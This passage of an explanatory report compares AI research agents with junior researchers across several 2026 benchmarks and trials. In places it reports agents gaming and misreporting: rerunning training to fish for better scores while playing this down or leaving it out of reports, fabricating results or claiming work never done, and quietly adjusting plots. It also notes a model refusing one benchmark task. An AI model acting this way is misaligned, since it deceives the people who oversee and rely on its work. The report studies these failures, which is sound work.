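How far these abilities extend is uncertain. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that they are mostly limited to abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Even this broader prediction does not cover the parts of research judgment that nobody knows how to test.

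Students tend to develop execution and judgment through the same work. A student who spends months repairing an instrument, for example, can also learn what a faulty measurement looks like. Training an agent with checkable rewards can improve its execution without improving its judgment. In the invented project on school mathematics problems, a program could reward an agent for writing a script that sorts the problems correctly. If two attempts produced working scripts, but only one also checked whether test problems had leaked into the training data, both would receive the same reward, and the training would not favor the more careful attempt. It could discourage the check if the extra work sometimes caused an attempt to run out of time.

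A student who skipped the check might learn from the omission later, when a colleague questioned the result or the next experiment contradicted it. The agent gets no such feedback in training, because its task ends when the script passes.

Carrying out a specified task also requires some kinds of judgment. An agent that tests a doubtful assumption before spending a day on it has more time for approaches that work, so it tends to score higher. Proving a hard theorem also requires many decisions about which approach to pursue. Training can therefore improve an agent's judgment about how to reach a goal, while teaching it much less about whether the goal was worth pursuing or the score measured the right thing.

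Agents that execute tasks better also produce more work for people to judge. Gusev and Bernal Neira told groups of agents to make progress in areas of optimization theory and physical science, without giving them any scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had written so many notes, draft papers and formal proofs that Gusev and Bernal Neira estimated they would need months to review everything. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they did not know how much of the rest was correct or new. Students rarely cause this problem, because they usually take longer to produce a result than their supervisor takes to read it.

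## How well agents choose what to test

An agent that can run an experiment for a few dollars still has to choose a good one. Researchers measured this skill in four ways in 2026. Two tests score how well a model chooses the next step toward a given goal, and the other two score how well it judges which research ideas are worth pursuing. The best model now outperforms experts at choosing experiments toward a fixed goal, but models have shown little ability to tell which ideas matter most.

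### Experiments toward a fixed goal

Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark consists of eight AI research tasks, each with a score to improve. They keep the tasks secret so that solutions can't end up in models' training data, but they published one example task that is not in the benchmark. It supplies about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, full of spam and cookie notices. The researcher must select 500 million tokens to train a small language model. All nine languages count equally toward the score, although the pool contains nearly 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. A sensible first experiment gives every language an equal share of unfiltered text, as a baseline. Later experiments could test how strictly to filter the pages or how often to repeat the Zulu text.

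The model or human attempting a task only describes experiments and reads reports on them. Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs all the code without knowing whether a person wrote the description. It is instructed not to fill in important missing details, interpret results or suggest what to try next. Two monitoring models enforce this by rejecting vague descriptions and reports that contain advice.

The fixed coding agent keeps programming skill out of the score, but it could also have handicapped the models, since they never see the code. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by having Opus 4.8 both choose the tests and write the code, and its result was about the same.

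Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing time on one specialized chip. A model's compute multiplier is the expert's computing time divided by the model's, with both times measured to the lower of their two final scores. The attempt that finished with the lower score counts as having used all 40 hours. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model instead finishes with a score that the expert reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. The overall figure is a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1. This method ignores how far a model gets beyond the expert's best score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and then converted the results into expert units.

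The 24 experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours first, and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. About three experts, and always at least two, attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard. Even with so few people per task, the standard is demanding, because it is compared with each model's average over six runs rather than its best run.

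Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, the highest of the 20 models. The plausible range is wide (1.15 to 4.37), mainly because results varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changes its multiplier. GPT-6 Astra scored 1.6, with a range that includes 1, so it may be no better than the experts. o1, the model Tao tried in 2024, scored 0.07. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert.

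Opus 5.5's final score averaged 1.14 on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert attempt scores 1. It ended only slightly ahead of the experts but reached their level much sooner, so the multiplier of 2.3 does not mean that its solutions were 2.3 times as good.

The best human attempts averaged about 49 proposed experiments, of which the experts canceled about five, while Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 and canceled one or two. Experts typically changed one thing at a time, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea partway. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. This habit does less harm on this benchmark because Jaffe and Sherburn designed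 the tasks to have scores with little noise.

Thinking more between experiments may help agents. Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 5 keep reasoning when it would otherwise have waited for results. It then often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment, habits that a supervisor might teach a student. It became about 1.4 times as efficient, but the plausible range is 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance.

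Neither the models nor the experts succeeded through original ideas. A model classified 540 of the models' final solutions and found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' solutions had none either. Of those, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe, and 8% altered a known component. On this evidence, an agent can be more efficient than an expert without being more inventive.

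The tasks also come with a clean score, which real research usually lacks. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data that models normally use to check their progress, so the models had to build their own tests. Opus 5 often used public data that resembled what it guessed was in the hidden test. The older Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, and its scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 on the harder versions. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the experts never attempted these versions, which might have slowed them too.

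### Next steps in real investigations

Anthropic tested a similar skill using its own researchers' work. It examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. Anthropic gave several Claude models only the work up to each of these moments and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the suggested step was better than the researcher's.

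The judge preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in 51% of cases. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the figure was 64%. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points.

The choice of moments favors the model. If two equally good researchers each pick a good next step 70% of the time, independently of each other, the second will do better in 70% of the moments when the first chose badly. A model could therefore score 64% and still be worse than the people it appeared to beat.

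Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not on equal terms. It also tested the models at 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a fifth of a researcher's decisions were detours and the rest were strong, a model with these scores would have the better idea about 29% of the time (0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%). The real proportion of detours is unknown, but a researcher who always followed the model's advice would give up many good decisions to avoid the bad ones. The advice would be more useful to someone who already suspected that the investigation was off course.

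The judge was also a Claude model, which might favor the way Claude models reason. It had the outcome of the researcher's step but could only predict the outcome of the alternative. *Turning compute into intelligence*, an article in Air Street Press, an investor's newsletter, quotes an Anthropic researcher who was more cautious. He felt that Mythos had better research taste than any earlier model but was still "not as good as your average researcher", by which he may have meant the average at Anthropic.

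### Ranking their own ideas

In *rTaste*, agents had to come up with both the question and the experiment. The study used seven papers on language technology from August and September 2026, recent enough that agents would find little follow-up work to repeat. Six models worked on each paper twice, once as a single agent and once as a small team of copies that drafted, criticized and merged ideas. Each attempt was meant to produce five experiments, for a total of 420, but one model's provider refused its requests on one paper, which left 415.

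For each experiment, the agent stated a hypothesis, set a numerical threshold that the result had to pass, and estimated the probability of passing. It then ranked its five experiments by how worthwhile they were. Separate copies of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol programmed and ran the experiments, with at most 45 minutes of machine time for each, and completed all but three. Three models then audited the results and rated their value, and two searched for earlier work that had already answered the question.

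The models judged 194 of the agents' experiments, or 47%, to be sound, valuable and new. The four larger models averaged about three such experiments in every five, and the two smaller models about one. An agent's five experiments cost about $15 on average, including the cost of running them.

About 66% of the ideas built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. As a test of obviousness, each model also listed ten follow-up experiments after reading only the paper. Of the agents' experiments, 44% matched something on those lists. For one paper, all eight attempts by the larger models began by checking the same argument in the same way.

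Models also differed in how original their proposed experiments were. Three reviewing models judged whether each idea went beyond the paper and whether it was non-obvious, meaning that at most one or two in ten researchers in the field would have thought of it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol supplied two-thirds of the ideas that met both criteria. Opus 5.5 supplied only 10 such ideas among its 65 experiments, although it was the best model on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks.

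Unlike some of the students in Lovitts's study, the agents in *rTaste* could always name a next experiment, but they had trouble knowing which of their own experiments was best.

An agent's top choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But it beat the experiment that the agent had written down first by only 3 percentage points, with a plausible range from −8 to 15. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five descriptions, chose about as well as the agent. The agent's top choice was no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

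Agents tended to write down their most obvious experiments first and then rank them in roughly the same order. Their first choice was the first experiment they had written in 47% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. They also favored experiments that were likely to pass. First choices passed their thresholds 47% of the time and last choices 29%. This preference might suit a student who needs a result before a deadline, but researchers learn little from an experiment with a predictable outcome.

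The agents had some skill at forecasting whether a result would pass the threshold. *rTaste* measured this with the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Lower is better: a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the result passes and 0.49 if it fails. The agents averaged 0.192, while predicting the usual pass rate every time would have scored 0.240. The fresh copies did about as well without searching the literature or reading the paper's code.

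Averaging the forecasts of all six models produced a slightly better score of 0.179. DellaVigna and Pope found a similar benefit from averaging academics' forecasts.

The thresholds that agents set were a rough guide to success, because counting passes would favor agents with lower thresholds. Four attempts on one paper tested the same idea, and the reviewers thought all four results supported it. The agents had set a threshold of 5 percentage points in three of the attempts, which passed, and 8 in the fourth, which failed.

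The main weakness of *rTaste* is that models made every judgment of quality. No human attempted the same task, so nobody knows whether a student's first choice would be right more than 38% of the time. Two of the three auditors were also among the models under test. In a check, the auditors caught 8 of 10 errors that another model had planted, with no false alarms. The two models that judged novelty agreed much less well: one considered 387 of the experiments new and the other 298. The agents also knew that all their experiments would run whatever order they chose, so they may have put less thought into ranking them.

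### Agreeing with researchers about what matters

In *TASTE*, a benchmark from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 short proposals for AI safety projects in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience read the proposals three at a time and gave each one an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher). Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

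Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. This excludes pairs that either researcher had scored equally. After the discussions, researchers who were strongly confident in a preference agreed 68% of the time with colleagues from outside their own discussion. Averaging the partners' original scores did not produce the same improvement, which suggests that discussion did more than pool their opinions.

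Baig and colleagues used a model to sort the recorded disagreements by cause. In 17% of them, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone did not know about earlier work, both of which a conversation can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% came from giving different weight to importance, practicality and novelty. These disagreements can remain even when researchers fully understand each other.

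The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, limited to cases where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two at least two points apart. A model has to predict which proposal that researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. In most pairs, the proposals answered different questions and often had different readers, so the estimate compares scores from researchers outside the original discussion, even if a different person scored each proposal.

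The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model, Claude Fable 5, was barely distinguishable from guessing. With 19 models tested, one might also reach 60% by luck. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% when it reasoned briefly to 60% when it reasoned at length, which is some sign of real ability.

Models had difficulty partly because they paid too much attention to the question. The researchers and the models were both told to judge an idea on its merits, not on how directly it answered the question. But when two proposals answered the same question, models often chose the more direct answer. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs.

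Models also gave little weight to novelty, even though they could recognize it. Baig and colleagues separately asked the five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but little or not at all with the models' own choices (−0.22 to 0.12).

A new student can learn what a research group values by watching its members judge ideas. Baig and colleagues tried something similar by showing models the researchers' scores, rankings and comments on other proposals. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 48% to 54%, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%, and either change could be due to chance. The models' written explanations are more informative, and show that the models often relied on shallow rules about a researcher's habits, such as usually giving a 3 and disliking projects that depended on artificial data. Olah's exercise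 of having a mentor rate a student's ideas is useful only if the student works out why the mentor liked some more than others, and most of the models' explanations did not identify such reasons.

The benchmark measures a model's agreement with researchers' preferences, but nobody carried out the projects, so the researchers' favorites might have failed. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, so a model's score depends heavily on matching that person's taste.

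In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also picked two of 40 model-written proposals and entered them in a real selection meeting without telling the selectors who wrote them. One finished 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that a model had written either. The 37th-place finish suggests that a model can write a respectable idea, but since the other proposal came last, even people who work on research taste may have trouble picking out the good ones.

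### Comparing agents with junior researchers

These results would be hard to reconcile if research taste were a single skill. Seven models took both Jaffe and Sherburn's test and Baig and colleagues' test, so their scores can be compared.

| Model | Compute multiplier (best expert attempt = 1) | Agreement with researchers on proposals (other researchers = 77%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 51% |
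| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 49% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 54% |

The two rankings are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. Opus 5 was about ten times as efficient as Opus 4.5 at choosing experiments but no better at predicting which proposals researchers preferred. Most of the differences in the last column could be due to chance, so the table cannot prove that the skills are separate, but it does show that one can improve greatly without a visible improvement in the other.

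Differences in feedback may explain this. An agent working toward a fixed score finds out within hours whether an experiment helped, and developers can train agents to choose such experiments using rewards that a program can check. No program can score how much a safety project matters, and the researchers in *TASTE* hardly agreed on this before they talked.

Only *TASTE* used people known to be early in their research careers, at least in AI safety. Jaffe and Sherburn do not report their experts' seniority, Anthropic does not give the seniority of the researchers whose detours it studied, and *rTaste* had no human participants. The best evidence on each side of the comparison therefore comes from different people doing different tasks.

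Even so, the results count against the profile claim. A junior researcher would probably use more computing time than the best expert on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, although nobody has tested this. If so, the best agents are better than juniors at choosing experiments toward a goal, while early-career researchers are better than agents at judging which projects are worth doing. Supervisors do not usually meet people with the agents' combination of abilities, because someone who designs experiments as efficiently as an expert has normally spent years in research and heard many arguments about which questions matter.

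However, the gap between 60% and 77% overstates the human advantage. Baig and colleagues chose pairs on which a researcher had a strong preference, and the same group had agreed only 53% of the time at the start. A junior researcher working alone may have much less reliable taste than one would infer from the 77% figure. Researchers in the same community may also agree because they share assumptions, which a model could reject without being wrong.

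A better comparison would give agents and junior researchers the same choices and then run the experiments. *rTaste* suggests giving each of them a fixed budget to divide among their own ideas, letting them change their plans after the first results, and measuring how much of the budget goes to experiments that prove worthwhile.

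## How well agents notice that a project has gone wrong

Once results arrive, whoever is running the project has to decide whether to believe them, whether they settle the question, and whether to continue in the same direction. Agents can often find a fault when asked to look for one, but they are much less reliable at suspecting a fault in the middle of a project, or at changing course after finding one.

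### Recognizing the better plan

For about six months, senior researchers supervised agents on 26 projects in fields such as applied mathematics, robotics and machine learning. The agents worked for weeks or months at a time, and the researchers checked on them several times a day and stepped in when a project was going wrong. Sun, Ren and colleagues (*Sci∏vot*, 2026) turned 248 of these corrections into a test of whether models can recognize the better plan.

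Each case pairs the plan the agent was about to follow with a corrected plan based on the researcher's intervention. The model receives both plans, along with the code, logs and progress notes from before the researcher stepped in, and must choose the better plan. The corrected plan counts as the right answer, so random guessing would be right half the time. Each model answered every case twice, with the order of the plans reversed the second time.

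In one project, an agent studied whether a language model improves when it passes text through the same layers several times. The agent needed test problems at several levels of difficulty for a small model with 0.8 billion weights. The model scored 0 out of 480 on three groups of programming problems. The agent planned to try the same problems on a model with 2 billion weights. It wrote in its notes that earlier checks had ruled out a grading fault.

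A score of zero on 480 problems is suspicious, because even a weak model might solve a few. The senior researcher told the agent to keep the small model and find suitable problems for it. A later audit found that the grading program had never extracted the model's answers from the surrounding text, so even a correct answer could score zero. The same faulty program would have graded the larger model's answers.

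Regrading the same outputs turned up 70 correct answers, about 15% of the total, but this did not fill the gaps in the range of difficulty. The small model was in fact weak at these problems, but the agent had no good evidence of that while the grader was broken.

Five models each answered this case twice, and seven of the ten answers were right. Claude Opus 5 gave one of the wrong answers, saying that "the blocker is not an evaluation bug". It had accepted the claim in the notes, although the grading code in the same record contradicted it.

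The models did much worse on a case about simulated cloth. The agent was adjusting a simulator with six settings to match recordings of real cloth. It had fixed four of the settings at zero in every run and searched for the best values of the other two. The best results kept landing at the edge of the search range, which often means that the right answer lies outside it. The agent planned to search the same range more finely, while the researcher wanted to fit all six settings. Nine of the ten answers favored the agent's plan. Opus 5 defended the zeros as a "human-authorized restriction", but the agent had chosen them itself, and using them in every run had made them look like a rule.

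Sun and colleagues also gave the cases to 13 PhD students and postdocs who had never worked on the projects. The models' scores in the first two columns come from runs with reasoning length set to medium.

| Who chose | Right with the project record | Right with only the two plans | Best score with the record, any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 63.7% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9% | 58.9% | 46.8% |
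| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1% | 46.8% | 37.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1% | 54.0% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2% | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| Average of the five models | 39.2% | 55.8% | – |
| PhD students and postdocs | 73.4% | not tested | – |

When given the record, four of the five models chose the wrong plan more often than the right one. The exception, GPT-6 Astra, was right on 72% of the cases with a suspicious result, but on only 55% of those in which the planned experiment would not have answered the project's question. An odd number is visible in the log, but a researcher has to keep the project's purpose in mind to notice that a sound experiment won't serve it.

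Many other cases concerned the size or order of experiments, and no simple rule would settle them. In one, the agent was about to process 200 items for every condition on an untested setup, even though it had already discarded a full-size batch because of a bug. The better plan was to start with 20 items. In another, the agent planned three short training runs that could only repeat a known failure, and the better plan was a single run eight times as long. The models mostly chose wrongly in both cases, and a rule to always start small would have corrected the first error but encouraged the second.

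### Why the project record made the models worse

Every model scored higher without the record, even though the record contains the evidence for the decision. The average score was 39.2% with the record and 55.8% without it. The difference was larger than chance would explain for every model except GPT-6 Astra.

Sun and colleagues point out that a record contains the agent's explanations as well as its observations, and some of those explanations are wrong. A model that reads the whole record is given reasons to treat the mistaken plan as the natural next step. In the grading case, the note about earlier checks made a larger model look like the sensible choice.

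Models may also be getting lost in long records. Older models often missed facts in the middle of a long text, but Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings about language models in *The shelf life of LLM findings* and found that this weakness had largely disappeared. They also found that models acting as judges had developed a stronger preference for their own output. This preference might draw models toward a plan that another model devised, but it cannot be the whole explanation. It should also have appeared when the models saw only the two plans, yet most of them then chose the researcher's correction slightly more often than not.

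Having the record did not always make the models' answers worse. In one robotics simulation, the agent had varied the stiffness of a soft surface 32-fold, but the surface's sag changed only from about 212 to 222 millimeters, so something was clearly limiting the movement. With the record, all ten answers favored checking the simulation first, compared with seven without it. This record contained an obvious anomaly, while those in the grading and cloth cases also contained a misleading account of what had happened earlier.

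The students and postdocs read the same mistaken explanations and still chose well. Nobody tested them without the record, so it is unclear whether they recognized that the explanations were wrong or would have scored even higher without them.

### Asking a model to think again

Sun and colleagues had each model reconsider its answer twice, much as a supervisor who doubts a student's plan might ask, "Are you sure?" The models could reread the record but received no hint about whether they had been right.

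In the first review, the models corrected 422 wrong answers and spoiled 302 right ones, raising average accuracy from 39.2% to 44.0%. This gain is weak evidence of useful reflection, because the models had more wrong answers than right ones to change. About 971 of their 2,480 answers were right before the review, and they abandoned 31% of those while correcting 28% of the wrong ones. Switching the same number of answers at random would have raised average accuracy slightly more, to about 45.5%.

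The second review lowered the average to 42.3%, as the models corrected 264 answers and spoiled 305. In one run of the grading case, Opus 5 first chose the larger model. On its first review, it admitted that it had trusted the notes too readily and switched to the right plan. On its second, it switched back, arguing that another set of programming problems had gone through an identical grading process and received normal scores, but the code showed that the two processes differed.

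Longer reasoning from the start did not reliably help either. Four of the models did somewhat better at the highest reasoning setting than at the lowest, but GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 36% to 29%.

### How far to trust the scores

These percentages do not show how often agents make bad decisions. Every case began with a researcher correcting an agent, so the many decisions that needed no correction are missing. Sun and colleagues then kept almost only cases on which the models' answers varied. Restoring a hypothetical 250 excluded cases would raise the average from 39% to about 70% if the models always got them right, or lower it to about 20% if they always got them wrong.

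The corrected plans also benefit from hindsight, because Grok 4.6, which wrote both plans for each case, based the corrected one partly on later findings from the project. In the grading case, the researcher had asked only for suitable problems, but the corrected plan included an instruction for the agent to extract the answers properly. The test therefore measures whether a model can recognize a good correction, which is easier than thinking of one.

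People scored 73.4% with access to an AI assistant that could explain the record and the differences between the plans. They were not simply following its advice, since the default assistant was GPT-5.6 Terra, the model with the lowest score. A more serious worry is that anyone who has read the record can often tell which plan continues the existing work. Participants knew something about the study before they agreed to take part, and someone who guessed that it was about corrections could have scored well by choosing the other plan.

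Even so, this is a rare direct comparison with people early in their research careers. These researchers beat the best model by ten percentage points, and the average model by much more, on decisions that agents had got wrong.

### Six days on an open question

Choosing between two plans is still much easier than noticing, alone and partway through a project, that a new plan is needed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder skill, using the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

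The first question was whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the weights. The second was how to build a warning system for models that make predictions from tables of data. The system had to detect when new data made such a model less accurate, without access to the correct answers.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. Each agent had computing time for experiments, $3,000 to spend on its own reasoning, and a five-day limit that was later extended to six. It could search the web, delegate work to copies of itself and request reviews from several AI tools.

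The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one bug in the harness, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. But they gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

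Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong, and identified five recurring failures.

| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what is publishable | Relied mainly on small, artificial or hand-picked data, then presented weak negative results as findings |
| Uncreative responses to problems | Answered criticism with caveats and narrower claims instead of a better experiment |
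| Ineffective backtracking | Repeated and adjusted experiments, but never started again with a new approach |
| Poor awareness of resources | Finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, despite being able to check the balance at any time |
| Drifting from instructions | Cut short the planned exploration and exceeded the page limit |

The warning-system project shows how these failures combined. The agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then decided to write a paper arguing that looking inside the model offered no advantage, although six rejected approaches were not enough to show this. Viet Nguyen, one of the human reviewers, called this "a huge leap".

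Such a leap is especially risky when the tests are small. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and a small test would confirm it 30% of the time if it is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. If the test fails, the chance that the idea is right is:

(0.5 × 0.70) ÷ (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 42%

A researcher whose idea fails a small test has learned very little and should probably run a better test. If a larger test would confirm a correct idea 90% of the time, a failure would lower the chance that the idea is correct to about 10%, which is a much better reason to give up. The agents treated failures in small tests like failures in large ones. They also tended to start with their most ambitious idea, so they discarded that one first.

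The agents had plenty of warning but did not act on it. A copy of the model, acting as a reviewer, never recommended accepting either paper in any round of revision. In its final review of the warning-system paper, it pointed out that six hand-designed measures could not establish the paper's main claim, which was essentially Nguyen's objection. But the AI reviews listed the most damaging problems beside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents also trusted the most lenient outside reviewing tool too much.

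Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favored their own approaches. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had made too little progress, which may have pushed them toward writing up negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. No student spent six days on the same questions, and many beginners would presumably have produced something worse, or nothing.

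### Do newer models do better?

The problem persisted when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the warning-system project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent found a realistic dataset, which the first had mostly done without, but its experiments were again too small and it again made no original contribution. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way from the first agent, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

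Some of the failures may be partly due to the harness, the software around the model. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news report from *Nature*, cites an outside opinion that a harness with stricter controls could fix some of them. Kirgis and colleagues had already asked the newer Claude Fable 5 to improve their harness using the logs of earlier trials. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples and did not fix the main problems. The team planned further runs with Opus 5 and Fable 5, but their published results cover only Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

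*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar test of newer models, in which Epoch AI asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way to train language models. Epoch AI compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5's achieved none.

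When the two models made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own.

The training data of Fable 5.1, a later model, probably included the human researchers' paper. The model began to build the method that had worked for them, but dropped it after several negative experiments. Agents can therefore misjudge disappointing results by abandoning a good idea too early, as well as by continuing a bad project for too long.

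Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, and the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake very similar to the broken grader. GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

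In a November follow-up that included the newest models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, tended to keep their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

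This last habit could undermine self-correction, because an agent that thinks its first draft is better than an expert's has little reason to revise it. The trial covers one small organization's tasks, and its standard is the work of Epoch AI's employees, who are not necessarily junior.

### Finding errors on request

Agents do far better when someone asks them to find an error. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors models could detect in papers that evaluate public policies. Early reasoning models found about 30%. By February 2026, the best models found roughly five in six, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, found 99% of the errors in papers that had one each. This figure doesn't account for false alarms, so a checker that raised many could score just as well.

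Agents are also good at monitoring. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents, which succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs trained models. When an agent checks a training run, someone has already decided that the run needs checking.

GPT-5.6 Sol found nearly every error in other people's papers but chose the faulty plan in about two-thirds of Sun and colleagues' cases. The tasks differ in many ways, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, an agent asked to find errors has been given a reason to think there may be some, whereas an agent in the middle of a project has to suspect a problem without being prompted.

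Asking an agent to check work can prevent some failures. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the main agent had instructions to verify the work it delegated to copies of itself, and it caught all five cases in which the copies invented or misrepresented results. But checking is less useful when the remedy is to discard several days of work, as the main agent's handling of the AI reviews shows.

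### Would a novice make the same mistakes?

No study has given agents and novices the same long project and compared their errors. The best available evidence comes from comparing agents' failures with what researchers have observed in students.

Losing sight of the question is a typical beginner's mistake. It played a part in 122 of the 248 cases Sun and colleagues collected. Most of the undergraduates in Schunn and Anderson's experiment also made this mistake, but the professors did not. On this point, agents look more like undergraduates than like doctoral students, who chose the right plan in most of Sun and colleagues' cases.

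Lovitts's study also describes students with a poor sense of what makes a paper worthwhile, and a first-year student might well think that six failed attempts amount to a discovery.

Researchers at every level commonly put too much trust in small experiments, including the experienced statisticians whom Kahneman and Tversky tested. The same mistake in agents is therefore only weak evidence that they resemble junior researchers in particular.

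Failure seems to affect students and agents differently. Failed experiments often shock new doctoral students, but when a test failed in the Kirgis study, the agents narrowed their claim and carried on to a finished paper that their own reviewer had rejected. A student in that position might panic, ask for help or work through the night, and a supervisor would notice any of these.

Even more strangely, agents leave time and money unused. Students often misjudge how long a task will take, but few would declare a project finished hours before the deadline when the latest review was a rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who cannot revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

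Students and agents forget instructions for different reasons, though the result may look the same. During a long project, a harness repeatedly condenses the agent's context to make room, and details such as a page limit can disappear. A student who has broken a rule once will probably remember it the next time, but an agent needs the rule to be back in its context.

The failure least typical of junior researchers is reporting work that was never done. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested nine agents, each of which wrote 15 follow-up papers on unpublished research directions from scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114, about five in six, failed an integrity check. The most common reasons were claims about work the agent had never done and numbers that contradicted its own records. Kirgis and colleagues found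 neither problem in their final papers, so these failures depend on the model, the task or the instructions. Fabricated results from a student would be grounds for a misconduct inquiry, and supervisors don't expect to find them nearly this often.

Supervisors of novices rely on signs of trouble that agents may not give. A confused student tends to produce messy code, late results and hesitant answers, but Claude's draft was polished, and nothing in it showed Schwartz that Claude had adjusted the plots.

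Agents' speed makes these errors harder for a supervisor to catch. A student who makes a mistake on Monday may have lost only a few days' work by the next weekly meeting. Both agents in the Kirgis study dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and handed in their papers within a week.

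## How agents could gain judgment: stored notes and further training

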